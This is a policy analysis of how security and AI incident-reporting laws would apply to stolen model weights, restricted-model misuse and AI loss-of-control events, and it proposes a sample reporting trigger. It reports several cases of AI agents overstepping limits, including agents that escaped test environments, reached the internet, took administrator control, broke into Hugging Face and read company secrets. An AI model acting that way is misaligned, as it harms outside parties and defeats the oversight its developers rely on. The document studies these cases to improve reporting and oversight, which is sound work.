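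The EU's NIS2 Directive covers "essential" and "important" entities, which provide services that the economy and society depend on, such as energy, transport, health care and cloud computing. Under Article 23, they must report significant incidents to a national cybersecurity response team or another national authority. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Because NIS2 is a directive, companies' duties come from the national laws that implement it, which can differ.

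NIS2 does not list AI developers as a category, but some may qualify as cloud computing providers. The directive defines cloud computing as a service that gives customers remote, on-demand access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources, and its preamble includes software offered as an online service. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet arguably fits this description. One that mainly does research for commercial use might instead fall under the directive's category for research organisations.

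The classification matters because the Commission has adopted more detailed rules for cloud providers. Under its Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. Private model weights are probably trade secrets, since developers take steps to guard them and they are valuable partly because nobody else has them. A developer that counted as a cloud provider would therefore probably have to report a theft of weights within 24 hours, even if the thief took no personal data and had not used the model.

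NIS2's reporting deadline is stricter than the Code of Practice's five-day deadline, and it would bind developers that have not signed the Code. NIS2 also has no exemption for models that are not yet on the market. But a developer could object that NIS2 is about protecting services such as the cloud service it sells, and that the theft of an unreleased model does not affect that service.

The table compares the five laws. The last column is an interpretation and assumes that the stolen weights contain no personal data.

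| Law | What it protects | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Does it cover a theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code 1798.82 | Residents' sensitive personal information | An unauthorised person acquires it | 30 days from discovery; for the Attorney General, 15 days after residents receive notice | Affected residents; the Attorney General if there are more than 500 | No |
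| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Investors | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days from deciding that it is material | The SEC and the public | Only if the developer reports to the SEC and the theft is material |
| CIRCIA (final rule pending) | Critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Probably, if the final rule covers the developer |
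| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data | A breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from becoming aware, where feasible | National data-protection authority | No |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Personal data | A breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people affected | No |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Essential and important services | A significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, a month more for a final report | National response team or authority | Probably, if the developer counts as a cloud provider |

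### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

None of the five laws seems to have required OpenAI to report the 2023 break-in, in which a hacker copied details of its technology from a staff forum. The hacker took no customer data, and a discussion of model design is not personal information under California's statute. Staff names on the messages would be personal data under the GDPR, if it applied, but their exposure was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Item 1.05 did not apply because OpenAI was a private company and the rule was not yet in force. CISA had not yet proposed its CIRCIA rule, and EU countries did not have to apply NIS2 until October 2024.

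The answer could be different if the same breach happened now. Details of how a leading developer builds its models are probably trade secrets, so a developer that counted as a cloud provider under NIS2 might have to warn a national authority within 24 hours. CIRCIA might also require a report once its rule takes effect, although the developer could argue that access to one staff forum is not a substantial loss of confidentiality.

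This is a better result than the AI safety laws would produce, since SB 53 and the Code of Practice probably would not require a report. General security law is broader here because it protects all kinds of company systems and secrets.

A report would also have let an agency that studies intrusions at many companies use other evidence to check OpenAI's belief that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

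### The advantages of familiar laws

Companies already know how to comply with these laws. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that many have set procedures for judging how serious a security incident is, and advises adding legal review to them before a new duty takes effect. An AI developer with customers in California and Europe needs such procedures anyway. Its security staff can decide within hours whether an intruder copied customer records, but few people have ever had to decide whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

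The recipients also have relevant skills. On November 9, 2026, CISA introduced a new form for voluntary reports, which collects details of malware, insider threats and the intruder's techniques in standard terms, so that its staff can compare reports and find links between incidents that seem unrelated. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, described the benefit as "one organization's detection is another's protection". Hugging Face and OpenAI needed that sort of comparison in July 2026. A state emergency-management office is less likely to have the staff or enough reports to make it.

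CISA could also seek information beyond the report itself, because CIRCIA lets it issue subpoenas and the 2024 proposal would require organisations to keep records of a reported incident for two years.

None of the five laws depends on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, so they would avoid the doubt about whether SB 53 applied to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A developer could also avoid some duplicate filing, because CIRCIA makes exceptions for reports to other federal agencies that have an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

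But even long-standing duties depend on someone inside the company reporting the incident internally. Austin cites a survey of 200 cybersecurity experts by the security company VikingCloud, in which 48% of the leaders said they had chosen not to report at least one material incident to their own leadership within the year. A security vendor has an interest in such findings, and the respondents may have used "material" more loosely than a securities lawyer would. Still, the survey is a reason to doubt that familiar procedures always work.

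### What a breach notice leaves out

The main weakness of this view is that these laws were written to protect people's data, investors and important services, not to protect the public from someone who has stolen a powerful model. When they cover a theft of weights, it is because the weights are valuable or the intrusion was serious, and the resulting report focuses on those facts.

If a publicly traded developer lost the weights of a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon, it would describe the likely effect on its business in a Form 8-K and tell CISA how the thief got in and which systems were reached. Public-health officials would need to know what the model can do, whether its safeguards still work on the stolen copy, and what sort of attack to prepare for. The developer could volunteer this information, but none of the five laws clearly requires it, and cybersecurity staff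 may not be able to assess it.

Misuse of a restricted model is another gap in these laws. The forum members who used Claude Mythos Preview took no personal data, as far as is known, and did not disrupt Anthropic's service. Anthropic had no public shareholders in April 2026. Even if Anthropic counted as a cloud provider under NIS2, the trade-secrets rule might not apply, because the group had no known access to the weights. CIRCIA is the least clear of the five, because its application would depend on whether CISA regarded access through a contractor's login as a substantial incident.

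These laws also put the duty to report on the organisation whose systems or data were breached. After the attack in July 2026, that was mainly Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents had broken in. OpenAI might have had to report the agents' access to its own secrets, but that report might not have mentioned Hugging Face. If a developer's model breaks into another company without damaging the developer's own systems, general breach law may require nothing of the developer, even though it is the only company that can explain why the breach happened.

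A defender of the view could answer that legislators should widen existing laws instead of writing new ones. California could add model weights to the information its breach statute protects, and CISA could add questions about stolen models to its form. The British government is considering something similar. It announced on October 12, 2026, that it would explore strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against risks from AI, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). It will also look at how to identify and report near misses, and its cybersecurity centre is working with the AI Security Institute on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents.

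Amending the existing laws would keep the familiar procedures and might fill much of the gap, but it would also mean conceding that the laws are not enough as they stand. Legislators would still have to decide which models are dangerous enough to matter and what a developer must reveal about them, the questions that made SB 53 and the RAISE Act hard to write. Meanwhile, US and EU officials are reconsidering the general laws for reasons that have little to do with AI. If the SEC rescinded Item 1.05 to save banks trouble, or CISA dropped its size test to spare smaller manufacturers, some AI developers would lose a reporting duty without anyone having considered its role as a safeguard against model theft.

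## The view that reports should follow what an event reveals about risk

An event can change what people know about a dangerous model even if it hurts nobody and exposes no customer data. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, want the duty to report to depend on that change. In July 2026, days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, they proposed that developers report the information "most likely to update the government or public's understanding of risks".

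SB 53's stated purpose is close to this view, though its definition of an incident is not. The law's findings, in the text on AGORA, describe reports as a way for the government to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" in models that may threaten the public. A capability can emerge long before anyone uses it to hurt people. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues similarly proposed that developers disclose safety-critical information to governments and to one another, and give the key parts to independent experts.

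### What developers would report

Arnold and Llerena suggest including information that:

- is unexpected;
- indicates advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, such as biology and hacking;
- demonstrates a failure of safety or security.

Any one of these could be enough. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer's security has failed, however ordinary the model. If a model solves a hacking problem that its developer thought was far beyond its abilities, the result is worth reporting even if every safeguard worked. The proposal therefore covers some events that are not breaches.

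The proposal would also require developers to report model theft and loss of control when nobody has been harmed. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. A developer can argue at length about whether it lost control of an agent or whether the agent deceived anyone. Even a developer that won that argument would still have to report the event if it was unexpected or showed that a safeguard had failed.

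Arnold and Llerena would require reports on a wider range of events, but would offset this by keeping most reports short. They would require more demanding disclosures only for events in the narrow categories in today's laws.

Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have limited rulemaking power to refine the list of reportable events. The list could shrink as well as grow, since a type of escape that was surprising in 2026 may teach officials little once they understand it. Agencies would also need powers to investigate, because they often cannot know what to ask until after a serious event. In the Hugging Face case, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how far the agents' safeguards differed from those on public models, how hard it was to regain control, and what OpenAI would change before it restarted testing. They do not expect companies to volunteer such details reliably, because a company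 that does so invites more scrutiny than one that stays silent.

### Facts that only a report can supply

Arnold and Llerena's criticism of SB 53's deception category applies to any trigger that requires a developer to know how dangerous an event was before reporting it. The government wants the report partly to learn how dangerous the event was. A health authority that wanted early warning of measles would ask doctors to report suspected cases before a laboratory confirmed them.

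The argument is limited by what a developer can know. A developer can often tell from its own records that someone copied a file or that an agent reached the internet, but not whether the event made a catastrophe more likely. The argument therefore strongly supports a trigger based on theft or escape. It gives less support to Arnold and Llerena's broader standard, because a developer may also need weeks of investigation to determine whether an event indicates "advanced capabilities." LawAI avoids this difficulty in its commentary on the EU rules by preferring observable facts.

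### Near misses

A reporting system based on risk would naturally cover accidents that almost happened. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief for the AI governance think tank GovAI, Zaheed Kara recommends requiring reports of near misses. These would include events that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Kara notes that the public learned of none of the recent incidents through existing reporting laws.

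The following month, three US federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA, issued voluntary guidance defining "super intelligence control incidents". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, such an incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that define its task or ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of ...".

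What counts as a near miss depends on what the reporting system is meant to prevent. Mythos 5's failed attempt to get malicious code into a real software project was a near miss on Wei and Heim's scale. Under the federal definition, it was probably a full control incident, because the model had already left the simulated network where it was supposed to work. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. A control near miss would come earlier, for example if staff found a gap in a test environment just before an agent could use it.

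Hoefer argues for collecting near misses because they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once. Near misses can also show which safeguards catch problems and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. But an agent may probe the same barrier hundreds of times in one test, and if an agency received a separate report for each attempt, it would learn very little from most of them.

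The White House has gone further than the voluntary guidance. In October its task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. The demand's legal force is doubtful. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on November 30 that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes.

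### OpenAI's proposal for California

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models for "potential serious incidents" during training and evaluation. The definition, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and put its "confidential information" at risk. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

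The word "could" makes part of this definition broad, since it seems to include failed attempts. The attack on Hugging Face clearly meets it. But the proposal is about what models do, so it leaves out intrusions by people. It would not cover the forum members who used Mythos Preview, a spy who copied OpenAI's weights, or the hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023.

The proposal also leaves out much of what models do. When OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's own stored secrets, the victim was not a third party, although the request for stronger internal protections might help prevent a repeat. The agents that took over the German wiki probably fall outside the definition too, unless they could have reached confidential information there. The proposal concerns training and evaluation, so it would not cover a released model that broke into a company.

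OpenAI's request, as worded, covers monitoring but not reporting. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the request as going beyond reporting, so OpenAI may assume that reports would follow. But unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect an attack like the one on Hugging Face within minutes and still have no clear duty to report it to the state.

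Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, suspects that the proposal would also suit OpenAI commercially. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller developers would have to pay for monitoring technology, staff and review committees, and that these costs could become a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made a similar point to Governor Newsom in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules. It wrote that large firms could absorb compliance costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot". It has since said that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

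Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they help OpenAI. Legislators could also limit the burden by applying the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers, as SB 53 does with safety frameworks. His objection is much weaker against a duty to send a short report, which costs far less than monitoring every training run.

Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) has a similar gap. In the September order, he asked state agencies for a definition of critical safety incidents "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers", but that item of the order mentions only losses of control, not thefts. After the agencies replied in November, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting" into law, according to CalMatters. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, 2026.

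### A sample trigger

A law based on these proposals could require a frontier developer to notify the state within 48 hours of reasonably believing that one of the following had happened, whether or not it harmed anyone:

- **Theft:** someone gained unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model that the developer keeps private.
- **Unauthorised use:** someone without permission used a model that the developer had restricted because of its dangerous abilities.
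- **Loss of control:** a model took significant actions that nobody had instructed, and got past a control that limited its task or kept it under human oversight.
- **New capability:** a model did something in biology, chemistry or hacking that the developer's latest risk assessment had judged to be beyond it.

The notice would give the date, the model, a few lines on what happened, and whether it was continuing. A fuller account would follow once the developer had contained the problem, and near misses would go into a quarterly report. The 48 hours come from California's November recommendations, the "reasonable belief" standard from New York and Illinois, and the loss-of-control item from the federal guidance. The rest follows Arnold and Llerena, except for the item on unauthorised use, which covers cases that a rule about weights would miss.

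In the summer of 2026, the trigger would have required OpenAI to file a notice before the attack on Hugging Face. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. The action was significant and apparently uninstructed, and OpenAI would not have had to decide whether it made a catastrophe more likely. The notice would have been due on July 7, the day testing resumed and four days before the attack began.

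A short notice from OpenAI would probably not have stopped the tests, but it might have helped on July 16, when Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems. An official who had read the notice could have asked OpenAI that day whether the agent was one of its own. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not link the agent to OpenAI until July 20.

Around May 26, an OpenAI team noticed agents breaking the rules by reaching the internet. If that was "significant", the notice was due about May 28, almost six weeks earlier than otherwise. OpenAI might well have said it was not, since on-call staff allowed the evaluation to continue after another alert in June. An agency with the power to make rules could settle this with a rule that any unauthorised internet access from a closed test counts as significant.

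Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, so it would also have had to report the forum members' use of the model as unauthorised. If Anthropic first learned of the access on April 21, the day Bloomberg published the story, its notice would have been due on April 23.

The state would have gained more from the fuller account in that case, because any records Anthropic kept could show what the group had asked the model to do and whether the group had used other unreleased models.

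### Who decides what is revealing

The sample trigger is a list because "reveals something about risk" is too vague to enforce. Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. An official who had never heard of a model leaving a test might find this alarming, while an engineer who had seen it many times might blame a badly built test and dismiss it.

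If the engineer's company decides what is "unexpected", its duty to report weakens as its models misbehave more often, because each case becomes less surprising. Arnold and Llerena's approach avoids this problem if the agency, not the developer, decides when a type of event has become familiar. But that requires an agency with enough technical staff and broad rulemaking power, which California's Office of Emergency Services lacks.

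Arnold and Llerena also answer that mistakes matter less when reports are short, because a developer in doubt can send one. The number of reports also looks manageable, at least for events like those already public. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action that four developers had disclosed between July and October 2026. He put the total, including other documented cases, at probably more than 80, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Eighty cases would be about 20 a month, but the figure is rough, and a legal duty to report might reveal many cases that are still private.

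Even when the list is precise, the developer still has to apply it to its own conduct. Google, for example, did not tell the public about Gemini's three hacks until The Wall Street Journal asked. A company that can keep such an event quiet may also convince itself that the event was not "significant".

Outside checks can reduce this problem. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data a developer must preserve. CalMatters reports that California's panel would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. The panel also wants independent auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing, however, that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

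These checks fit the idea behind SB 53, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Ziosi and her co-writers explain in their Carnegie Endowment report that the law trusts developers to disclose evidence about risk and gives government bodies the power to verify it. They want California to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents, and they treat how to triage that information as one of the main early choices. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

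### The incentive not to look

A developer cannot report an event it has not noticed, so a wider duty to report may give it a reason not to look. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Some of the evidence was evidently already in the companies' own records. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18 went undetected until late September, so a 48-hour deadline that ran from discovery would not have started for more than two months.

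Arnold and Llerena would address this by setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a developer could not avoid having to report by assessing less. OpenAI's proposal would also help by making developers watch their models for what Arnold and Llerena would have them report, and each proposal is considerably weaker without the other.

Periodic reports could also help. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument from METR and other evaluators that regular reports save time and remove the pressure to rush an assessment just before a model's release. Legislators could add near misses to the quarterly risk summaries that large frontier developers already send to California, along with a description of how the developer searched for them. Officials could then distinguish a company that reviewed 100,000 test runs and found nothing from one that reviewed none.

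How fast developers should report is less settled. Arnold and Llerena think many events, including the Hugging Face attack, allow a more relaxed schedule than the 48 hours that California's panel recommended. A brief first notice would satisfy much of both positions. OpenAI's handling of the Medicare portal breach shows why such a notice is useful. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

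Fuller reports create legal risk for the companies that write them. Hoefer points out that an honest account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that this risk is not just theoretical. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. An overly generous safe harbour would protect a developer that had ignored weeks of warnings, so legislators might limit the protection to the act of reporting and still hold the developer responsible for the failure.

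## Whether a stolen model is a safety problem before anyone is hurt

Suppose someone copies the weights of a private frontier model, and months pass with no sign that he has used them. The Code of Practice requires the developer to report the theft, but SB 53 does not. This difference reflects a disagreement about whether the danger begins when the thief gets the files or only when he uses them to hurt someone.

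No developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. Both sides therefore argue from what a thief could do with them and from experience with open-weight models.

### What a thief gains

Toner (2026) pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a thief gets a frontier model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief can also modify the model or build on it. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

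A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring, filters and bans. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers permanently lose these safeguards when they release a model's weights, and that people who have the weights can often easily remove the model's trained refusal of harmful requests. AISI was discussing models that developers publish on purpose, but both points would also apply to stolen weights.

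Theft is less dangerous than open release in one respect. Anyone can download a published model, while a spy agency that steals one has good reason to keep it to itself. But most people who download a model mean no harm, and a thief has already shown he is willing to break the law. Publication also warns defenders, who can test the model and prepare for what it can do. If a model is stolen secretly, they don't know they need to prepare unless the developer discloses the theft.

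### Injuries that nobody traces to the theft

Under SB 53, unauthorised access to weights counts as a safety incident only if it "results in" death or injury. A developer can't know this has happened unless it has noticed the theft. Somebody must also discover that an AI model contributed to the harm and identify that model as the stolen one.

The developer may not notice the theft. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that Chinese operatives could take weights undetected for long periods. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

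Identifying the model may be even harder. Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken into its systems only by comparing evidence with OpenAI, and a thief would not share evidence. A model's description of itself is also poor evidence. Mahmood notes that V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, often identified itself as ChatGPT.

In many cases where someone is hurt, investigators would have less evidence than Hugging Face had. If a criminal used a stolen model to write software that shut down a hospital's computers, investigators might recover the software but find no trace of the model.

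The "results in" condition therefore makes the duty to report depend on whether the theft led to harm, which the theft itself makes hard to discover. The duty is less likely to arise when the thief is more careful. The developer also has little reason to look for a connection between the theft and any harm, since finding one could bring a lawsuit as well as a duty to report. If the state suspected a developer of wrongly failing to report, the state would have to prove the connection itself.

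Police and intelligence agencies trace some attacks, and a defender of the condition could argue that they could tell the developer what they find. But the government would then already know the most important fact, so the developer's report would add much less.

### How long a stolen model keeps its advantage

Many models would be harmless in a thief's hands. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship, scores about 126. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in April 2026, scores about 152. Someone who stole GPT-4 now would have a worse model than they could download for free. The theft would be a crime and a serious breach, but hardly a safety incident.

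The best closed models do not stay ahead of open-weight models for long. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers measured the lag from the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

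The four-month figure may be too low. It rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must exceed that of the model it is catching up with. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the comparison omits some of the strongest closed models because developers have not released them.

AISI measured hacking ability separately and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because there were fewer simulated networks than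 short tasks.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research estimated that open models trail by about 5.7 months on hacking, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months in October 2026.

If these averages hold, a thief who took the best closed model on its release day would have about four months before the public could download a model with similar general ability, and four to seven months before it could download one with similar hacking ability. A model stolen three months before its release could keep its advantage in hacking for seven to ten months. A thief who took a model that had already been on sale for six months might gain almost nothing.

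The lag measures how long the thief has something that others lack, not how long the model can do harm. A stolen model that can write a working cyberattack can still write one a year later, when free models can do the same. By then the theft adds less to the danger, and people may be better prepared. Software companies can use the months before open models catch up to find and fix the weaknesses that the best models would exploit. AISI's figures don't cover biology, where defences such as vaccines usually take longer to prepare than a software update.

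Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, draws a stronger conclusion from the progress of open models. He takes a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. If so, stealing a restricted model would only give someone early access to abilities that everyone will soon have. Epoch AI researchers gave this view some support in October, when they reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

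Tests of the most difficult hacking give this argument less support. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The Decoder reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in joint tests by CAISI and AISI but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. AISI also warned that its figures for how far open models lag do not show how soon they will match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

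It is also inconsistent to require a report when someone steals a model but let another company publish an equally capable one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly does not cover open ones. Defenders of open models argue that these models also help with security. Hugging Face, for example, used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

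These objections are good reasons not to treat every theft as a safety incident, but they don't justify waiting until someone is hurt. If a stolen model's advantage lasts only a few months, a warning is useful only if it comes early. California's 15-day reporting deadline would take up about an eighth of a four-month lag even if it were counted from the day of the theft. A report made only after an injury might arrive when anyone could already download a similar model.

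The lag may also depend partly on copying. Mahmood argues that Chinese models stay a steady few months behind American ones because Chinese developers copy the American models. Toner thinks other factors are at least as important, including innovation by Chinese scientists. But to the extent that Mahmood is right, how quickly open models catch up is a weak reason to worry less about theft.

### Secrets that are not weights

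A developer's algorithmic secrets are the private methods it uses to design and train models. Toner observes that such a secret may be only a few sentences long, and that researchers often carry them in their heads when they change jobs. The hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 took secrets of this kind.

In January 2026, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Mahmood says Ding took more than two thousand pages. Toner describes much of the material as information about Google's AI chips.

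One good stolen idea could improve every model a competitor trains for years, while a stolen model becomes outdated. But the thief still needs chips, data and skilled staff to build anything dangerous. Stealing training code, the software that carries out the training, saves him more work, but he still needs all three. These thefts give health officials and software companies no particular attack to prepare for, and a duty to report every leaked idea would be unworkable because departing employees take ideas with them.

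The theft of algorithmic secrets or training code is therefore usually a matter for police and counterintelligence agencies, not a safety regulator. An exception would be a theft that revealed how a developer's safeguards work. Someone could use that knowledge against a model already on sale, which could put other people in danger immediately.

### Access without a copy

Unauthorised use of a restricted model, like the forum members' use of Mythos Preview, is less dangerous than theft of its weights because the developer can cut off access. But an intruder could still find a serious software flaw in an afternoon and use it long after losing access. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which are working attacks on software weaknesses.

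A safety report could be especially useful here because the developer may know exactly what the intruder asked the model. The report could identify the software at risk so that its makers could fix it. The case for a report is strong when the developer restricted the model because of what it can do, but weak when the model is unfinished or the developer is keeping it private for commercial reasons.

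### Copying a model's behaviour

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can send millions of requests through the ordinary paid service and train its own model on the answers, though the developer's terms usually forbid it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, and said that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

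Anthropic made larger claims later in the year. In a letter to US lawmakers, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Lawfare, a website on national-security law. In September it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to a news story about that report on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million exchanges over a period that began in May, and Anthropic had disrupted attacks from seven Chinese developers.

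Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so it has an interest in the accusations. It said it had traced the accounts through technical data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Toner considers the evidence of distillation by Chinese companies strong. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and CISA made similar accusations in September against six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and the three that Anthropic had accused in February.

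Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quote Tian Feng, a Chinese AI expert. He blamed the allegations about Alibaba on "technological hegemony anxiety" and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. The newspaper said Alibaba had not responded to its request for comment. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common but objects to the fraudulent accounts and to competitors using its models to train their own.

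It is less clear whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and it warned in its letter about Alibaba that China would reach Mythos Preview's hacking ability sooner. But Toner points out that distillation cannot copy a whole model. It mostly produces training data, and she thinks the public evidence does not show how much it has helped.

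The tests of Kimi K3, a model from one of the accused companies (Moonshot), fit parts of both accounts. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, although Moonshot may have chosen weak ones. It was far behind the American models on the hardest hacking tasks, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might partly explain the gap. If so, distillation may transfer everyday skills better than the rare ones that make a model dangerous.

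Distillation should not usually require a safety report. A competitor that distils a model has broken a contract and perhaps the law, but has not taken the weights, and separate reports on thousands of accounts would overwhelm a regulator. Developers also have a reason to publicise distillation themselves, because they are accusing a rival, whereas they have no such reason to announce the theft of their weights. A single report on a whole campaign would make sense if the campaign clearly targeted a dangerous ability, such as finding software weaknesses. The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February mostly targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

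A broader definition of an incident would include all of them. *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, covers the September accusations. Its summary, which is AI-generated and not an official OECD view, emphasises intellectual property and national security. A safety regulator could reasonably leave intellectual property to the courts.

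### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

In April 2026, Toner gave the Senate three examples of stolen AI trade secrets, none of them a known theft of model weights: the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, the Ding case, and the breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers.

The same month, Mahmood told the House committee that "insiders believe" foreign governments regularly steal frontier weights. His source was a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, and he did not name a stolen model, a thief or a date. The claim may be true, but a belief attributed to unnamed insiders is weak evidence, and he was arguing for a larger government role in protecting AI companies.

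Theft is at least feasible. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the think tank RAND, found many areas where frontier developers could improve their security immediately, but concluded that resisting more sophisticated attackers would take large investments over a longer period. In 2026, both witnesses thought the danger remained. Mahmood judged that current protection for weights was probably inadequate, and Toner said that American AI companies were still vulnerable to intruders and disloyal employees.

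Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which makes them difficult but not impossible to steal. Hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, although a developer probably guards its weights more closely than a supplier guards training data.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that there have been none. A developer that noticed one might not have to report it, and a report to the EU's AI Office would not necessarily become public. A duty to report thefts would therefore help show how often they happen, even if most stolen models turned out to be harmless.

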